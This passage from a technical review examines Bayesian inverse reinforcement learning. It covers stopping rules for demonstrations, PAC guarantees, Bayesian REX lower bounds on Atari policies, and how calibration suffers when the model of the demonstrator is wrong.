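A robot can also use a bound on policy loss to decide when to stop asking for demonstrations. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) had a learner compute the VaR of its loss from each possible starting state. The learner requested a demonstration from the state with the highest VaR and stopped when every value was below a threshold.

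They tested the bound in a simulated table-setting task, in which a robot learned where to place a vase or a spoon. The loss was the distance between the robot's placement and the correct one. Averaged over 100 trials, the 0.95 VaR bound was above the largest error found in 200 test arrangements, and it became tighter with more demonstrations. But the average bound can be above the true error even if the bound fails in many individual trials, and the paper doesn't report how often it failed.

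Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the stopping decision in more detail. Their main criterion divides the policy's loss by the loss of a policy that acts at random:

normalised loss = (V* − V_robot) / (V* − V_random)

Each V is an expected return under the same reward. A ratio of 0 means the robot's policy is optimal, and 1 means it is no better than random. The robot stops when a 95%-confidence upper bound on the α-quantile of this ratio is at or below a threshold ε. Rescaling the reward doesn't change the ratio, and neither does adding a constant to the reward in a never-ending task, so users can choose ε without knowing the reward's units.

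The other criterion is for a robot that already has a usable policy:

improvement = (V_robot − V_baseline) / V_baseline

The robot stops when a lower bound on this improvement exceeds the user's target. The improvement depends on where the reward's zero is set. Returns of 3 and 2 give an improvement of 50%, but adding 8 to both reduces it to 10%. If the baseline's return is negative, the formula gives a better policy a negative score. The criterion therefore makes sense only when the rewards have a meaningful zero and the baseline's return is positive.

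Both rules check the bound after every demonstration. With an exact posterior, repeated checking does no harm, because whenever the robot stops, the posterior probability that the loss is below ε is at least α. At least a fraction α of stops are therefore correct, on average over the prior. Sampling error can accumulate, though. If the true quantile stays just above ε for ten checks and each check has a 5% chance of giving too low a bound, the robot has a 40% chance of stopping early. The error is small because the quantile was already close to ε. A posterior that is too narrow is a more serious problem, since it can meet the criterion long before the policy is good enough.

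### Accuracy of the stopping rule in simulation

Trinh and colleagues first tested the bounds in 5×5 gridworlds with four features, using α = 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. Each demonstration was a single action in one state. The bounds held in almost all worlds and approached zero after five or six demonstrations.

They then tested the stopping rule in gridworlds, a driving task, Lunar Lander, and Lavaworld, where a robot must reach a goal smoothly while avoiding lava. The simulated demonstrators acted optimally from randomly chosen states. They set α to 0.95 and tried values of ε from 0.1 to 0.5. The rule was compared with two simple alternatives. One stops when the learned policy hasn't changed for several demonstrations in a row. The other holds out some demonstrations and stops when the policy matches all of them.

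They scored each rule with an F1 score:

F1 = TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN))

TP counts correct stops, FP counts stops at which the loss was still above ε, and FN counts cases where the robot failed to stop although the loss was already low enough. For gridworlds and driving, the VaR rule scored close to 1.00 at every threshold. It scored significantly higher than the rule that waits for an unchanged policy, but not higher than the rule based on reserved demonstrations, which needed many more demonstrations. For these two tasks, the unchanged-policy rule needed slightly fewer demonstrations than the VaR rule but often stopped too early.

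The F1 score is an imperfect measure of safety because it penalises stopping too early and stopping too late equally. If 10% of stops are premature and the robot never misses a chance to stop, F1 is still 0.95. A score close to 1.00 rules out many premature stops. The improvement criterion had F1 scores between 0.95 and 1.00, and Trinh and colleagues attribute the lower ones to stopping too late. They also tested safety more directly by counting how often each bound held when the robot stopped, and this share stayed high at all thresholds.

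Letting the robot choose the states for its demonstrations reduced the share of states it needed by about 13%, with no loss of accuracy. Hoeffding-style bounds would have required between 65,000 and 3.7 million demonstrations to reach the same thresholds.

The rule also tolerated some mistakes in the demonstrations. Its accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% of demonstrations were suboptimal. Premature stops increased sooner but stayed below 5% until about 20% were suboptimal. These results look more robust than Brown and Niekum's at β = 50, but the experiments used different tasks and measures, so the percentages don't establish a general tolerance for noise.

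### The user study

Trinh and colleagues then recruited 11 people from a university campus. Each person taught a simulated robot in six rounds, one for each combination of the three stopping rules and two environments, without knowing which rule was in use. In the gridworld, participants received a reward function with a colour for each type of terrain. In the driving task, they wrote their own by weighting the three lanes, collisions and dirt. They gave the robot one action at a time until it signalled that it had enough, then rated how well its policy matched their intentions, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The VaR rule used α = 0.95 and ε = 0.3.

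| Measure | VaR rule | Unchanged policy | Reserved demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld: share of states demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Gridworld: average rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: share of states demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Driving: average rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The VaR rule needed significantly fewer demonstrations than either alternative in both environments. Its ratings were also the highest, but the differences were not statistically significant. On average, 14% of the participants' actions in the gridworld and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal under the reward they were supposed to follow.

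The study shows that people can teach a robot this way with little effort and are mostly satisfied with the result. It gives only indirect evidence about whether the bounds held, because a high rating doesn't mean the normalised loss was below 0.3, particularly since people may find it hard to judge a whole policy from a display.

The researchers knew every reward function, so they could have tested this directly by computing the true loss at each stop and counting how often it exceeded 0.3. The paper reports no such count. The sample would also have been small, and even with no failures in the 22 rounds that used the VaR rule, the true failure rate could have been as high as 13%.

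That missing count affects how to interpret another result. The VaR rule needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from people than from simulated demonstrators at the same threshold. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people chose more informative states than the random ones in the simulations, which is plausible. But a learner that treats mistakes as deliberate choices also becomes confident too quickly and would stop early. The ratings make a large failure unlikely but can't distinguish between the two explanations.

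### Probably approximately correct policies

Some later work tries to guarantee that the learner eventually meets such a stopping criterion. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy probably approximately correct (PAC) if its loss is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ under the reward posterior. Trinh and colleagues use the same condition, apart from the normalisation. However, δ is now the posterior probability of an unacceptable loss, so 1 − δ corresponds to Brown and Niekum's α.

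The method chooses the starting state of each demonstration. For each state, it classifies the current policy's action as correct, approximately correct or wrong compared with each alternative. It then requests the demonstration that should reveal the most about these classifications.

Requesting a demonstration at the state with the highest VaR can be less efficient than requesting one at another state. Suppose a learner chooses between actions worth +2 and −2, then between actions worth +10 and −10, without knowing which action is better in either case. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first state has the higher VaR because a learner starting there can make both mistakes. But a demonstration of the first choice leaves an expected loss of 9.5, averaged over the two starting states, while a demonstration of the second leaves an expected loss of 1.

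Bajgar, Gould and colleagues prove that their method reaches the PAC condition after a finite expected number of queries. The proof has three steps:

1. If no policy meets the condition, there must be a state in which the current policy's action has a posterior probability of at least δ/|S| of being worse than the best action by (1 − γ)ε or more. Here |S| is the number of states.
2. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would behave differently in that state depending on whether the policy's action is right or wrong, so a demonstration there yields at least a minimum expected amount of information.
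3. The learner starts with a limited amount of uncertainty, so it can gain that minimum only a limited number of times.

The theorem shows that the learner won't get stuck requesting useless demonstrations. One earlier method did, repeatedly querying a state where all actions were equally good. The theorem's upper limit on the number of queries isn't a useful estimate. It is about 9 trillion for the paper's 10×10 gridworld with five actions, β = 4 and ε = δ = 0.1. In the experiment, a variant that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the condition within 50 queries. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues don't claim that their limit is tight.

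The theorem also doesn't show that the policy's true loss is below ε with the stated probability. The PAC condition is about the posterior, and the proof assumes a known β. Testing this would require stopping each run when the condition is first met and counting how often the true loss exceeds ε. The paper instead reports average true losses and posterior losses over 16 random worlds.

One of these averages, for true loss in the 10×10 worlds, was zero by step 50. Losses can't be negative, so if that average is exact, none of the 16 policies failed at that point. Even so, 16 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 17%, above the 10% that the condition allows. The learner also had the correct β and used MCMC. The researchers had tried a variational method but found its uncertainty estimates too unreliable for choosing queries, which is consistent with AVRIL's poor coverage in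 gridworlds.

### Related guarantees

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to safety constraints. It assumes that the reward is known and infers which behaviour the demonstrator considers unacceptable. The user chooses a confidence level, and the method aims to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. With few demonstrations, the constraint is very strict and the resulting policy earns little reward. If the reward is below the user's target, the method indicates that more demonstrations are needed to relax the constraint.

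A neural network produces the parameters of a beta distribution over values between 0 and 1, and the confidence level comes from a quantile of that distribution. Training makes the expert's demonstrations likely under the learned constraint, but this doesn't by itself ensure that a 90% constraint is strict enough 90% of the time. The confidence level therefore needs to be tested like a VaR bound, by running repeated trials with a known constraint and counting the failures.

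Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do not use a reward posterior. Their learner chooses the environment for each demonstration, such as a maze with different walls, and looks for a reward that leads to good policies in all of these environments. They prove a bound on the loss that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random demonstrations. Like a confidence interval, the bound applies to each fixed reward that meets their assumptions. They assume, among other things, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the level of randomness in the demonstrator's choices is known.

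The guarantee holds only after a warm-up period in which the learner tries each environment in turn. The required length depends on the true reward, so a user can't compute it. In the experiments, Villin and colleagues used a third of the demonstrations for the warm-up. The method often did better with no warm-up, but the guarantee doesn't apply in that case.

They report the average loss in the worst environment over 20 runs, but not how often the loss exceeded the bound. In a simulation, the experimenter knows the true reward, so they could compute the required warm-up and the bound and count these cases, which an ordinary user could not do.

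## Performance bounds from Bayesian reward extrapolation

The loss bounds in the previous section require computing the best policy for every sampled reward, which would take far too long for a video game. Bayesian reward extrapolation (Bayesian REX), which Brown and colleagues published in 2020, avoids this by learning from preferences and by bounding a policy's return instead of its loss. It gives a lower bound with a stated probability of 95%. The published experiments test whether the bounds rank policies correctly, but not how often the bounds hold.

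### Computing the bound

The method starts from a set of demonstrations and preferences between them. In the Atari experiments, the demonstrations were 12 games played by partly trained agents, and the game scores determined all 66 pairwise preferences. The learner saw the screen with the score masked. The method then has five steps:

1. Train a neural network to turn each screen into 64 numbers, called features and written φ(s). The training tasks include reconstructing the screen, predicting which action came between two screens, and predicting which of two demonstrations ranks higher.
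2. Freeze the network and write the reward as a weighted sum of the features, R(s) = w · φ(s).
3. Draw samples of the weights w by MCMC, using the Bradley-Terry likelihood with β = 1. A trajectory's return is w · Φ, where Φ is the sum of its features, so the program computes Φ once and reuses it for every w.
4. Run the policy under evaluation 100 times and average its summed features to get Φ_π.
5. Multiply Φ_π by every sampled w, sort the resulting returns, and report the 5th percentile as the lower bound.

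The prior treats all weight vectors of length 1 as equally likely, except that it rules out any that give the lowest-ranked demonstration a negative return. Brown and colleagues say this only shifts the range of returns, but it also changes which rewards are possible, because the weights have a fixed length and the reward has no constant term. The restriction favours rewards that are positive on average across the steps of the demonstrations, and therefore policies that survive for a long time.

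The sampler took 200,000 steps. Discarding the first 5,000 and keeping every twentieth leaves 9,750 samples, but these carry much less information than 9,750 independent ones. The 12 demonstrations constrain at most 12 of the 64 directions in which the weights can vary, and in the rest the sampler has to cover the whole range the prior allows. At the default step size, a random walk over an unconstrained 64-dimensional sphere would give only about as much information as 77 independent samples. The share of the posterior below the reported 5th percentile would then have a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Unlike Brown and Niekum's earlier loss bound, this one does not allow for sampling error.

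### The guarantee and its units

Brown and colleagues define the problem as finding a bound that satisfies

P(V(π, R*) ≥ bound(π, D)) ≥ 1 − δ

Here V(π, R*) is the policy's expected return under the demonstrator's true reward R*, and δ is 0.05 for a 95% bound. With a correct model and sampler, the 5th percentile meets this condition on average over the prior. According to the paper, its bounds are safe only if the pretrained features are good, the sampler mixes rapidly, and the preferences are accurate.

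Because the weights have length 1, predicted returns are not in game points and cannot be meaningfully compared with game scores. One Beam Rider policy, for example, had a lower bound of 31.5 and an average score of 2,586.7. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019), an earlier workshop paper, notes that the scale of the true reward is unknown and that the results are therefore most useful for comparing policies.

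### Policies that do nothing

For each of five games, Brown and colleagues evaluated four policies, A to D, saved at successive stages of training on the game score. They also evaluated a policy that never acts. In some games an idle player survives until the emulator times out, so a learned reward that is slightly positive at every step can give this policy a high predicted return.

| Game and policy | Predicted mean return | Lower bound | Average game score | Average steps |
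|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 480.6 | 1,373 |
| Beam Rider, B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703.4 | 1,413 |
| Beam Rider, C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,828.5 | 2,390 |
| Beam Rider, D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 | 2,965 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |
| Seaquest, A | 24.3 | 10.8 | 338.6 | 1,078 |
| Seaquest, D | 55.8 | 25.3 | 887.6 | 2,265 |
| Seaquest, does nothing | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 | 99,994 |

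In Beam Rider, the idle policy has the highest predicted mean but by far the lowest bound. This is the paper's best evidence that the posterior's width can help detect reward hacking, meaning behaviour that earns a high learned reward without doing what the demonstrator wanted.

In Seaquest, the same check failed badly. The idle policy's bound was 33 times that of policy D, the best of the five. The predicted mean per step was 0.025 for both policies, which suggests that the learned reward barely distinguished good play from idleness and that its total depended mostly on the number of steps.

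Brown and colleagues then added a 3,000-step segment of idle play to the demonstrations, ranked it last, and reran the sampler. The idle policy's bound fell to −578.2, below D's bound of 1.5. One extra demonstration was enough to correct the order, but someone had to suspect this particular failure first.

In Enduro and Space Invaders, the bounds put all seven policies tested in the correct order, including two trained on learned rewards. Episode length doesn't explain the Enduro result, because the idle policy and policy A both lasted about 3,322 steps but had bounds of −31.7 and 48.2. Outside Enduro, the order of policies A to D is weaker evidence, because better policies usually survive longer. Ranking these four by episode length alone gives the correct order in Beam Rider, Breakout and Seaquest.

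### Correct order and correct coverage

Bounds can rank policies correctly and still fail much more often than they should. Suppose the Beam Rider posterior had kept the same means but been ten times narrower. The bounds for A to D would have been 16.2, 21.6, 43.4 and 55.0, and the idle policy's −63.5, which leaves the order unchanged. But if the original width was correct and the returns were roughly Gaussian, these narrower "95%" bounds would hold only about 57% of the time.

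Conversely, a bound of −1,000,000 for every policy would almost always hold but wouldn't help identify the best one. Ranking experiments therefore can't confirm the stated 95% confidence level, however many policies they include.

The idle policies allow one rough check. They score 0, so if the true reward is the game score multiplied by a positive factor, their true return is also 0 and a positive lower bound is wrong. The bound was positive in three of the five games: 842.5 in Seaquest, 3.8 in Space Invaders and 1.0 in Breakout. This is not a fair estimate of coverage, since five policies are few and the researchers chose them partly to exploit the learned reward. One could also object that the zero point of the learned returns is arbitrary, as Brown and colleagues' description of their prior implies, but then the inequality in the guarantee has no definite meaning until someone fixes the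 zero point.

### Policies trained on the learned reward

Policies trained on the posterior mean reward scored higher than the best demonstration in all five games. In Breakout, the policy averaged 390.7 points, while the best demonstration scored 32. High scores, like low policy loss, don't test whether the posterior's width is right.

The bounds were less reliable for these stronger policies. The next table gives the Breakout results, including those for a policy trained on the single most probable reward. After the first evaluation, Brown and colleagues added two games to the 12 original demonstrations. They ranked one game by that policy above the originals and one idle game below them.

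| Breakout policy | Average game score | Initial lower bound | Bound after two added demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 15.8 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| C | 27.7 | 5.8 | 12.1 |
| D | 41.2 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| Trained on the most probable reward | 401.0 | −370.2 | 289.1 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 1.0 | −13.5 |

The initial bounds rank the best policy last and the idle policy above A. The low bound for the best policy is not necessarily a calibration error. No demonstration had reached the upper layers of bricks, so, as Brown and colleagues point out, the preferences did not rule out that only the lower ones should be hit. A cautious posterior should therefore place high uncertainty on this policy's return, even though the policy turned out to be very good.

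The two added demonstrations came from the policies whose order had been wrong, so the corrected ranking shows that the posterior updates sensibly on new preferences, but not that the correction generalises. A test on a different idle or high-scoring strategy would show whether it does.

In Beam Rider, the method also overrated a policy trained on the reward it had learned, which is the more dangerous mistake. Brown and colleagues compared the first 2,000 steps of three policies to remove the effect of episode length. A policy trained on the game score averaged 2,135.2 points and had a bound of 19.5. The policy trained on the most probable learned reward averaged 649.4 points but had a higher bound, 38.1. A third policy, which dodged enemy fire by moving back and forth, averaged 2.2 points and had the lowest bound, 10.2.

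Selection probably contributes to this error, because training favours policies whose return the posterior overestimates. If the other sampled rewards also overestimate the return, taking the 5th percentile does not remove the error.

### Human play

To test behaviour unlike that of the trained agents, one of the authors recorded several styles of play. In Beam Rider, all four recordings lasted 1,000 steps and the bounds had the correct order:

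- Playing well scored 1,092 points and had a bound of 5.8.
- Trying but playing badly scored 396 and had a bound of 4.5.
- Pretending to play while avoiding hits on enemies scored 176 and had a bound of 2.4.
- Seeking enemy bullets without shooting scored 0 and had a bound of 0.8.

The Enduro results were also sensible. Good driving had the highest bound, −113.2, and ramming other cars had the lowest, −214.3. Again, all the recordings had the same length.

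In Space Invaders, the recordings ended at different times, and longer survival raised the bound even when the player scored nothing.

| Space Invaders behaviour | Game score | Steps | Bound for the full recording | Bound for the first 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays well | 515 | 1,225 | 89.2 | 22.8 |
| Shoots only two columns of aliens | 315 | 728 | 25.9 | 15.0 |
| Fires rapidly without dodging | 210 | 638 | 18.6 | 17.1 |
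| Shoots its own shelters | 80 | 712 | 20.6 | 13.3 |
| Hides behind a shelter | 0 | 938 | 39.0 | 13.8 |
| Fires but tries to miss | 0 | 867 | 29.9 | 11.3 |
| Keeps moving and never shoots | 0 | 722 | 19.8 | 11.9 |
| Seeks enemy fire | 0 | 266 | −13.2 | not tested |

Over the full recordings, hiding ranked second, above a player who scored 315 points. Over the first 600 steps, the three highest-scoring styles had the three highest bounds, although the second and third were in the wrong order. The learned reward therefore contains some information about good play, but differences in survival time can outweigh it. Cutting every recording to the same length isn't a general solution, however, because in many tasks surviving longer is better.

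These results come from one player and one recording of each style. Game scores determined every preference used for training, so the results test how the method evaluates human behaviour, not how well it learns from human preferences.

### Comparison with an ensemble and dropout

The paper's appendix compares Bayesian REX with two common ways of estimating a neural network's uncertainty. One is an ensemble of five reward networks, trained on the same ranked demonstrations but with different starting weights and different snippets. The other is Monte Carlo dropout, which makes 50 predictions, each with a random half of the last layer's weights switched off, and uses them as samples of the reward.

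The appendix reports the bounds game by game. They can be summarised by two counts:

| Method | Games in which the bounds put A to D in the correct order | Games in which the idle policy's bound was below all four |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian REX | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Ensemble | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

No method was best at both ordering the trained policies and giving the idle Seaquest policy a low bound. Bayesian REX made one error in ordering the four trained policies, in Seaquest, where C had a bound of 25.4 and D had 25.3. Dropout ordered them all correctly but gave the idle Seaquest policy a bound of 10,478.5, compared with 214.2 for D. The ensemble avoided this error, giving the idle policy a bound of −28,209.7, but it ranked the weakest trained Seaquest policy above the three better ones.

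The ensemble's bounds reflect ordinary variation between games as well as uncertainty about the reward, while Bayesian REX's reflect only uncertainty about the reward. This is because Bayesian REX averages a policy's features over 100 games before applying the sampled rewards, whereas the ensemble keeps the games separate. The researchers subtracted each network's average prediction for policy A, which removes any disagreement between networks about A's average return, so A's bound of −119.5 in Beam Rider must come from differences between games. Averaging over games first would make the comparison fairer and might improve the ensemble's ranking of A to D.

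Five networks are also too few to estimate the 5th percentile of reward uncertainty precisely, because the ensemble's lower tail depends heavily on whichever network gives the lowest predictions. Small ensembles have the same problem in later work on language models.

### Why frozen features can hide uncertainty

Because the features are frozen, every sampled reward function uses the same features to describe a screen. If the network maps an idle screen and an ordinary one to the same 64 numbers, every sample gives them the same reward. The posterior then contains no uncertainty about the difference in their rewards, even if no demonstration showed an idle player.

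Suppose the preferences imply that ordinary screens are worth 0.02 per step, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Idle screens have the same features, so they get the same reward distribution. Its 5th percentile is 0.0118 per step, which gives a policy that idles for 99,994 steps a lower bound of about 1,180. More preferences about ordinary play would shrink the standard deviation and raise the bound.

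If the posterior also included networks that distinguish the two screens, some of them would give idleness a negative reward. Suppose this adds an independent uncertainty with a standard deviation of 0.03 per step. The 5th percentile then falls to −0.03, and the bound for the whole run becomes about −3,000. The average prediction is the same in both cases, but the user can tell only from the second bound that the behaviour is unfamiliar.

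*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, identifies this as a general limitation of Bayesian methods applied only to the last layer. An ensemble of complete networks can represent some of the missing uncertainty because its members learn different features. This may explain why the five-network ensemble gave the idle policy a low bound in every game.

Frozen features don't always lead to overconfidence. If unfamiliar behaviour produces features in directions that the demonstrations didn't constrain, the sampled rewards will differ widely. This probably happened with the idle policy in Beam Rider and the high-scoring policy in Breakout. But whether unfamiliar behaviour produces such features depends on the pretrained network, and the posterior includes no uncertainty about that network.

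The two versions of the method show how much the features can matter. With Brown and Niekum's features, which were learned only from rankings, the idle Breakout policy had a bound of −134.9, the lowest of the seven policies tested. With the later features, its bound was 1.0, above that of policy A. Both versions used the same 12 demonstrations and preferences, but they also differed in the prior, the scaling of the weights and the length of the idle game, so the features may not explain the whole change. The workshop paper suggests that its posterior may have ranked policies less well in some games because the features overfitted to the rankings.

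Pretraining also had a large effect on the learned reward. In Beam Rider, policies scored below 200 when Brown and colleagues left the ranking task out of pretraining and above 5,000 when they included it. A user who isn't sure which features are right could repeat the procedure with several pretrained networks and pool the samples. This would combine the speed of last-layer sampling with some of the ensemble's variety, but the coverage of the pooled samples would still need testing.

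### Later tests

The Atari results date from 2019 and 2020. A literature search found no later study that replicates them with independent demonstrations or counts how often Bayesian REX's return bounds hold. Some later work uses the method as a baseline. For example, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) trains policies to do well under many of the rewards in a posterior and compares them with policies from Bayesian REX. This comparison tests a way of using reward uncertainty but doesn't check whether the stated probabilities are right.

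The closest later test is in Zhou and Biyik (2026), *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. They compared five methods, including last-layer MCMC (for which they cite Brown and colleagues), on 12 simulated control tasks. Each method learned from 68 simulated preferences between short stretches of behaviour. They then compared the predicted probability of each preference with how often such predictions were correct.

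Across all tasks, last-layer MCMC and the paper's own method had the smallest calibration errors, ahead of a five-network ensemble and dropout. This is encouraging evidence for sampling only the last layer. However, the test pairs were 50-step segments from the same kind of data as the training pairs. Good calibration on such short segments doesn't imply that a bound will hold for a policy that idles for 100,000 steps, because a small shared error in the reward per step adds up over the run.

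Zhou and Biyik also tried preferences from several human annotators. None of the five methods predicted these well, possibly because the annotators disagreed with one another. Zhou and Biyik did not test bounds on a policy's return under any person's reward.

### An experiment to test the stated 95%

To compare their method with ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, Brown and colleagues generated 100 random 6×6 gridworlds with known rewards. They reported average policy loss, which fell from 0.421 with five ranked demonstrations to 0.019 with ten. Because the rewards were known, they could also have run a first test of their bounds by computing a lower bound in each world and checking it against the true return, much as Trinh and colleagues later did for bounds on loss.

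The same kind of test is possible with the Atari features:

1. Keep the pretrained network, the 12 demonstrations and the average features of policies A to D and the idle policy.
2. Draw a true weight vector w* from the prior.
3. Simulate the 66 preferences from the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1.
4. Run the sampler on these preferences and compute the lower bound for each policy.
5. Record whether the true return, w* · Φ_π, is at least as high as the bound, and repeat with a new w*.

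The units match because w* also has length 1. The experimenter should choose in advance which demonstration must have a non-negative return and apply that rule both when drawing w* and when running the sampler. On the original laptop, 1,000 repetitions would take about a week. The standard error for each policy's coverage would be 0.7 percentage points, small enough to detect a serious sampling problem.

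This test can't detect missing features, because every true reward in it is a weighted sum of the features the learner has. A second experiment should use true rewards that aren't built from the network's features. The experimenter could record quantities such as points, survival time and lives lost, combine them with random weights, and then, for each combination, rank a new set of demonstrations and repeat the whole method, including pretraining.

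Now the true and learned rewards have different units, so the bound needs to be on a quantity that doesn't depend on them. One option compares the policy with two reference demonstrations, one ranked near the top and one near the bottom:

relative return = (V_π − V_low) / (V_high − V_low)

If the two demonstrations score 100 and 600 and the policy averages 850, the policy's relative return is 1.5. Multiplying every return by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change it. The experimenter computes the relative return under every sampled reward, takes the 5th percentile, and checks whether the relative return under the true reward is at least that high. The two demonstrations should be far enough apart in rank that V_high exceeds V_low in almost every sample.

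With 200 independently drawn rewards and one policy for each, the standard error would be 1.5 percentage points at 95% coverage, which is small enough to detect a drop to 90%.

Results should also be reported separately for ordinary policies, policies trained on the learned reward, and policies designed to exploit it. If the bound holds for 95 ordinary policies but fails for all five policies designed to exploit the reward, overall coverage is still 95%.

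## Calibration when the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Most of the good results so far, including those from Bajgar and colleagues' gridworld coverage test, come from learners that had the correct model of the demonstrator. Nobody knows β for a real person, and people also plan badly, learn as they go and overlook options. If the assumed model is wrong, even exact inference can give a posterior that is too narrow or centered on the wrong reward, and more demonstrations may not help.

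### Assuming too high a β

Suppose a person chooses repeatedly between actions A and B. One of them is better by 1 unit of reward, and the learner starts with equal odds on which. Under the Boltzmann model, the person picks the better action e^β times as often as the worse one. Each choice of A therefore multiplies the odds that A is better by e^β, and each choice of B divides them by the same amount. After k more choices of A than of B,

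P(A is better | choices) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βk))

If the person's β is 1 and k = 2, the odds are e² ≈ 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88.1%. A learner that assumes β = 3 calculates odds of e⁶ ≈ 403 to 1, a probability of 99.8%.

| Lead of A over B | Correct probability that A is better | Probability reported with β = 3 | True chance of error divided by reported chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 95.3% | 6 |
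| 2 | 88.1% | 99.8% | 48 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.9994% | 2,900 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 99.999998% | 160,000 |

As the lead grows, the gap in percentage points shrinks, but the learner understates its chance of error by a growing factor. This matters most to users who rely on the posterior to rule out rare failures. After ten choices, the worse action is ahead in 2.8% of runs, and in all of those runs the learner is at least 99.8% sure that the worse action is better.

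Assuming too low a β makes the learner underconfident. With β = 0.5 and a lead of 2, it gives a probability of 73.1%. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) argues that underestimating β is the safer mistake. It proves that whenever a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

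Ghosal and colleagues simulated gridworlds with 1,000 candidate rewards. When the demonstrator was very noisy, a learner that always assumed β = 1 did much worse than one with the correct β. Underestimating β did less harm. This agrees with Brown and Niekum's finding that loss bounds often failed at β = 50. However, Ghosal and colleagues measured the regret of the policy that was best for the posterior mean, which doesn't test the posterior's width.

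They also tested a remedy on seven people. Each person gave demonstrations and comparisons for five known reward functions, and the researchers used four of these to estimate β before inferring the fifth. The estimated β led to lower regret than β = 1 for demonstrations, which were difficult to give because the controls were slippery. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

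### How more data can strengthen a wrong conclusion

In the two-action example, the learner eventually identifies the better action because the size of the difference is fixed at 1 in its model. If it instead estimates the difference while assuming β = 3, its estimate converges to 1/3, because a third of the difference with three times the β predicts the same choices. Starting from a flat prior, its 90% interval is about 0.21 to 0.46 after 100 choices and 0.32 to 0.35 after 10,000, and neither interval contains the true value of 1.

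The general rule is that the posterior concentrates on the reward under which the assumed model best fits the person's behaviour. For two candidate rewards R₁ and R₂, the log odds in favour of R₁ grow on average by

n × [D(R₂) − D(R₁)]

over n choices. D(R) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's actual choice probabilities to those the model predicts under R. It is zero for a perfect fit and larger for a worse one. If R₁ fits even slightly better, the odds in its favour grow exponentially, whether or not R₁ is true. Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another, so it can put almost all the probability on one that fits badly.

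A wrong β has a limited effect on decisions if the learner can rescale the reward, because shrinking every value by the same factor leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Villin and colleagues derive a bound on the demonstrator's resulting loss that grows with the square of (true β / assumed β − 1). This bound is 54 times as large when the assumed β is three times the true value as when it is 10% too high. If the learner fixes the scale, as Bayesian REX does with its unit-length weights, it can't compensate for the error by rescaling and may become overconfident about which reward is correct.

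A bias in planning can do more damage. Suppose a person can take a reward of 1 now or a reward of 4 after four steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth 4 × 0.9⁴ = 2.62, so waiting is better. But the person plans as if the discount factor were 0.5, which makes the later reward worth 0.25. With β = 1, they take the immediate reward 68% of the time.

Suppose a learner is given the immediate reward and the correct β = 1, but assumes the person plans with a discount factor of 0.9. It estimates the later reward at about 0.38, because 0.38 × 0.9⁴ is also 0.25. After 1,000 choices, its 90% interval for that reward is about 0.21 to 0.55. A policy based on this posterior always takes the immediate reward and loses 1.62 each time. The model still predicts the person's choices perfectly, so a held-out check in the same task would not reveal the error.

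### Simulated planning biases

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight departures from perfect planning by changing one part of the planning equation at a time. For example, a short-sighted demonstrator had a lower discount factor, and an optimistic one overestimated the probability of good outcomes. The main tests used 20 random decision problems with 10 states, two actions and 64 candidate rewards. Chan and colleagues computed each posterior exactly, so approximation errors could not affect the results.

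Each posterior was scored by its log loss, −log P(R* | D), where R* is the true reward and D is the set of demonstrations. If all 64 rewards are equally likely beforehand, a learner that ignores the demonstrations has a log loss of log 64 ≈ 4.16. A learner that treated every demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10 had a much higher loss than one with the correct model, and sometimes a higher loss than the prior.

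A calibrated posterior can't have a worse log loss than the prior on average, so this result implies miscalibration, even though log loss doesn't measure coverage.

A learner with an approximate model of the demonstrator's bias often did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. This was true when the learner assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, and when it confused two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a limited planning horizon.

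A bias can make demonstrations more informative if the learner models it correctly. In a simulated driving task with four candidate rewards, uniform guessing would give a log loss of 1.386. When drivers planned seven steps ahead, they behaved much the same under every reward, and the learner's log loss was 1.383. When they planned three steps ahead, the log loss was 0.690, because they left the road to overtake when the reward for speed was high enough.

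### Demonstrators who are still learning

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) studied demonstrators who improve with practice. The 5×5 gridworld had a hole and two reward states. Each reward was a whole number from 0 to 4, giving 25 possible reward functions, each with a prior probability of 4%. The simulated demonstrator updated its estimates of action values after every trajectory and chose among actions with β = 2.

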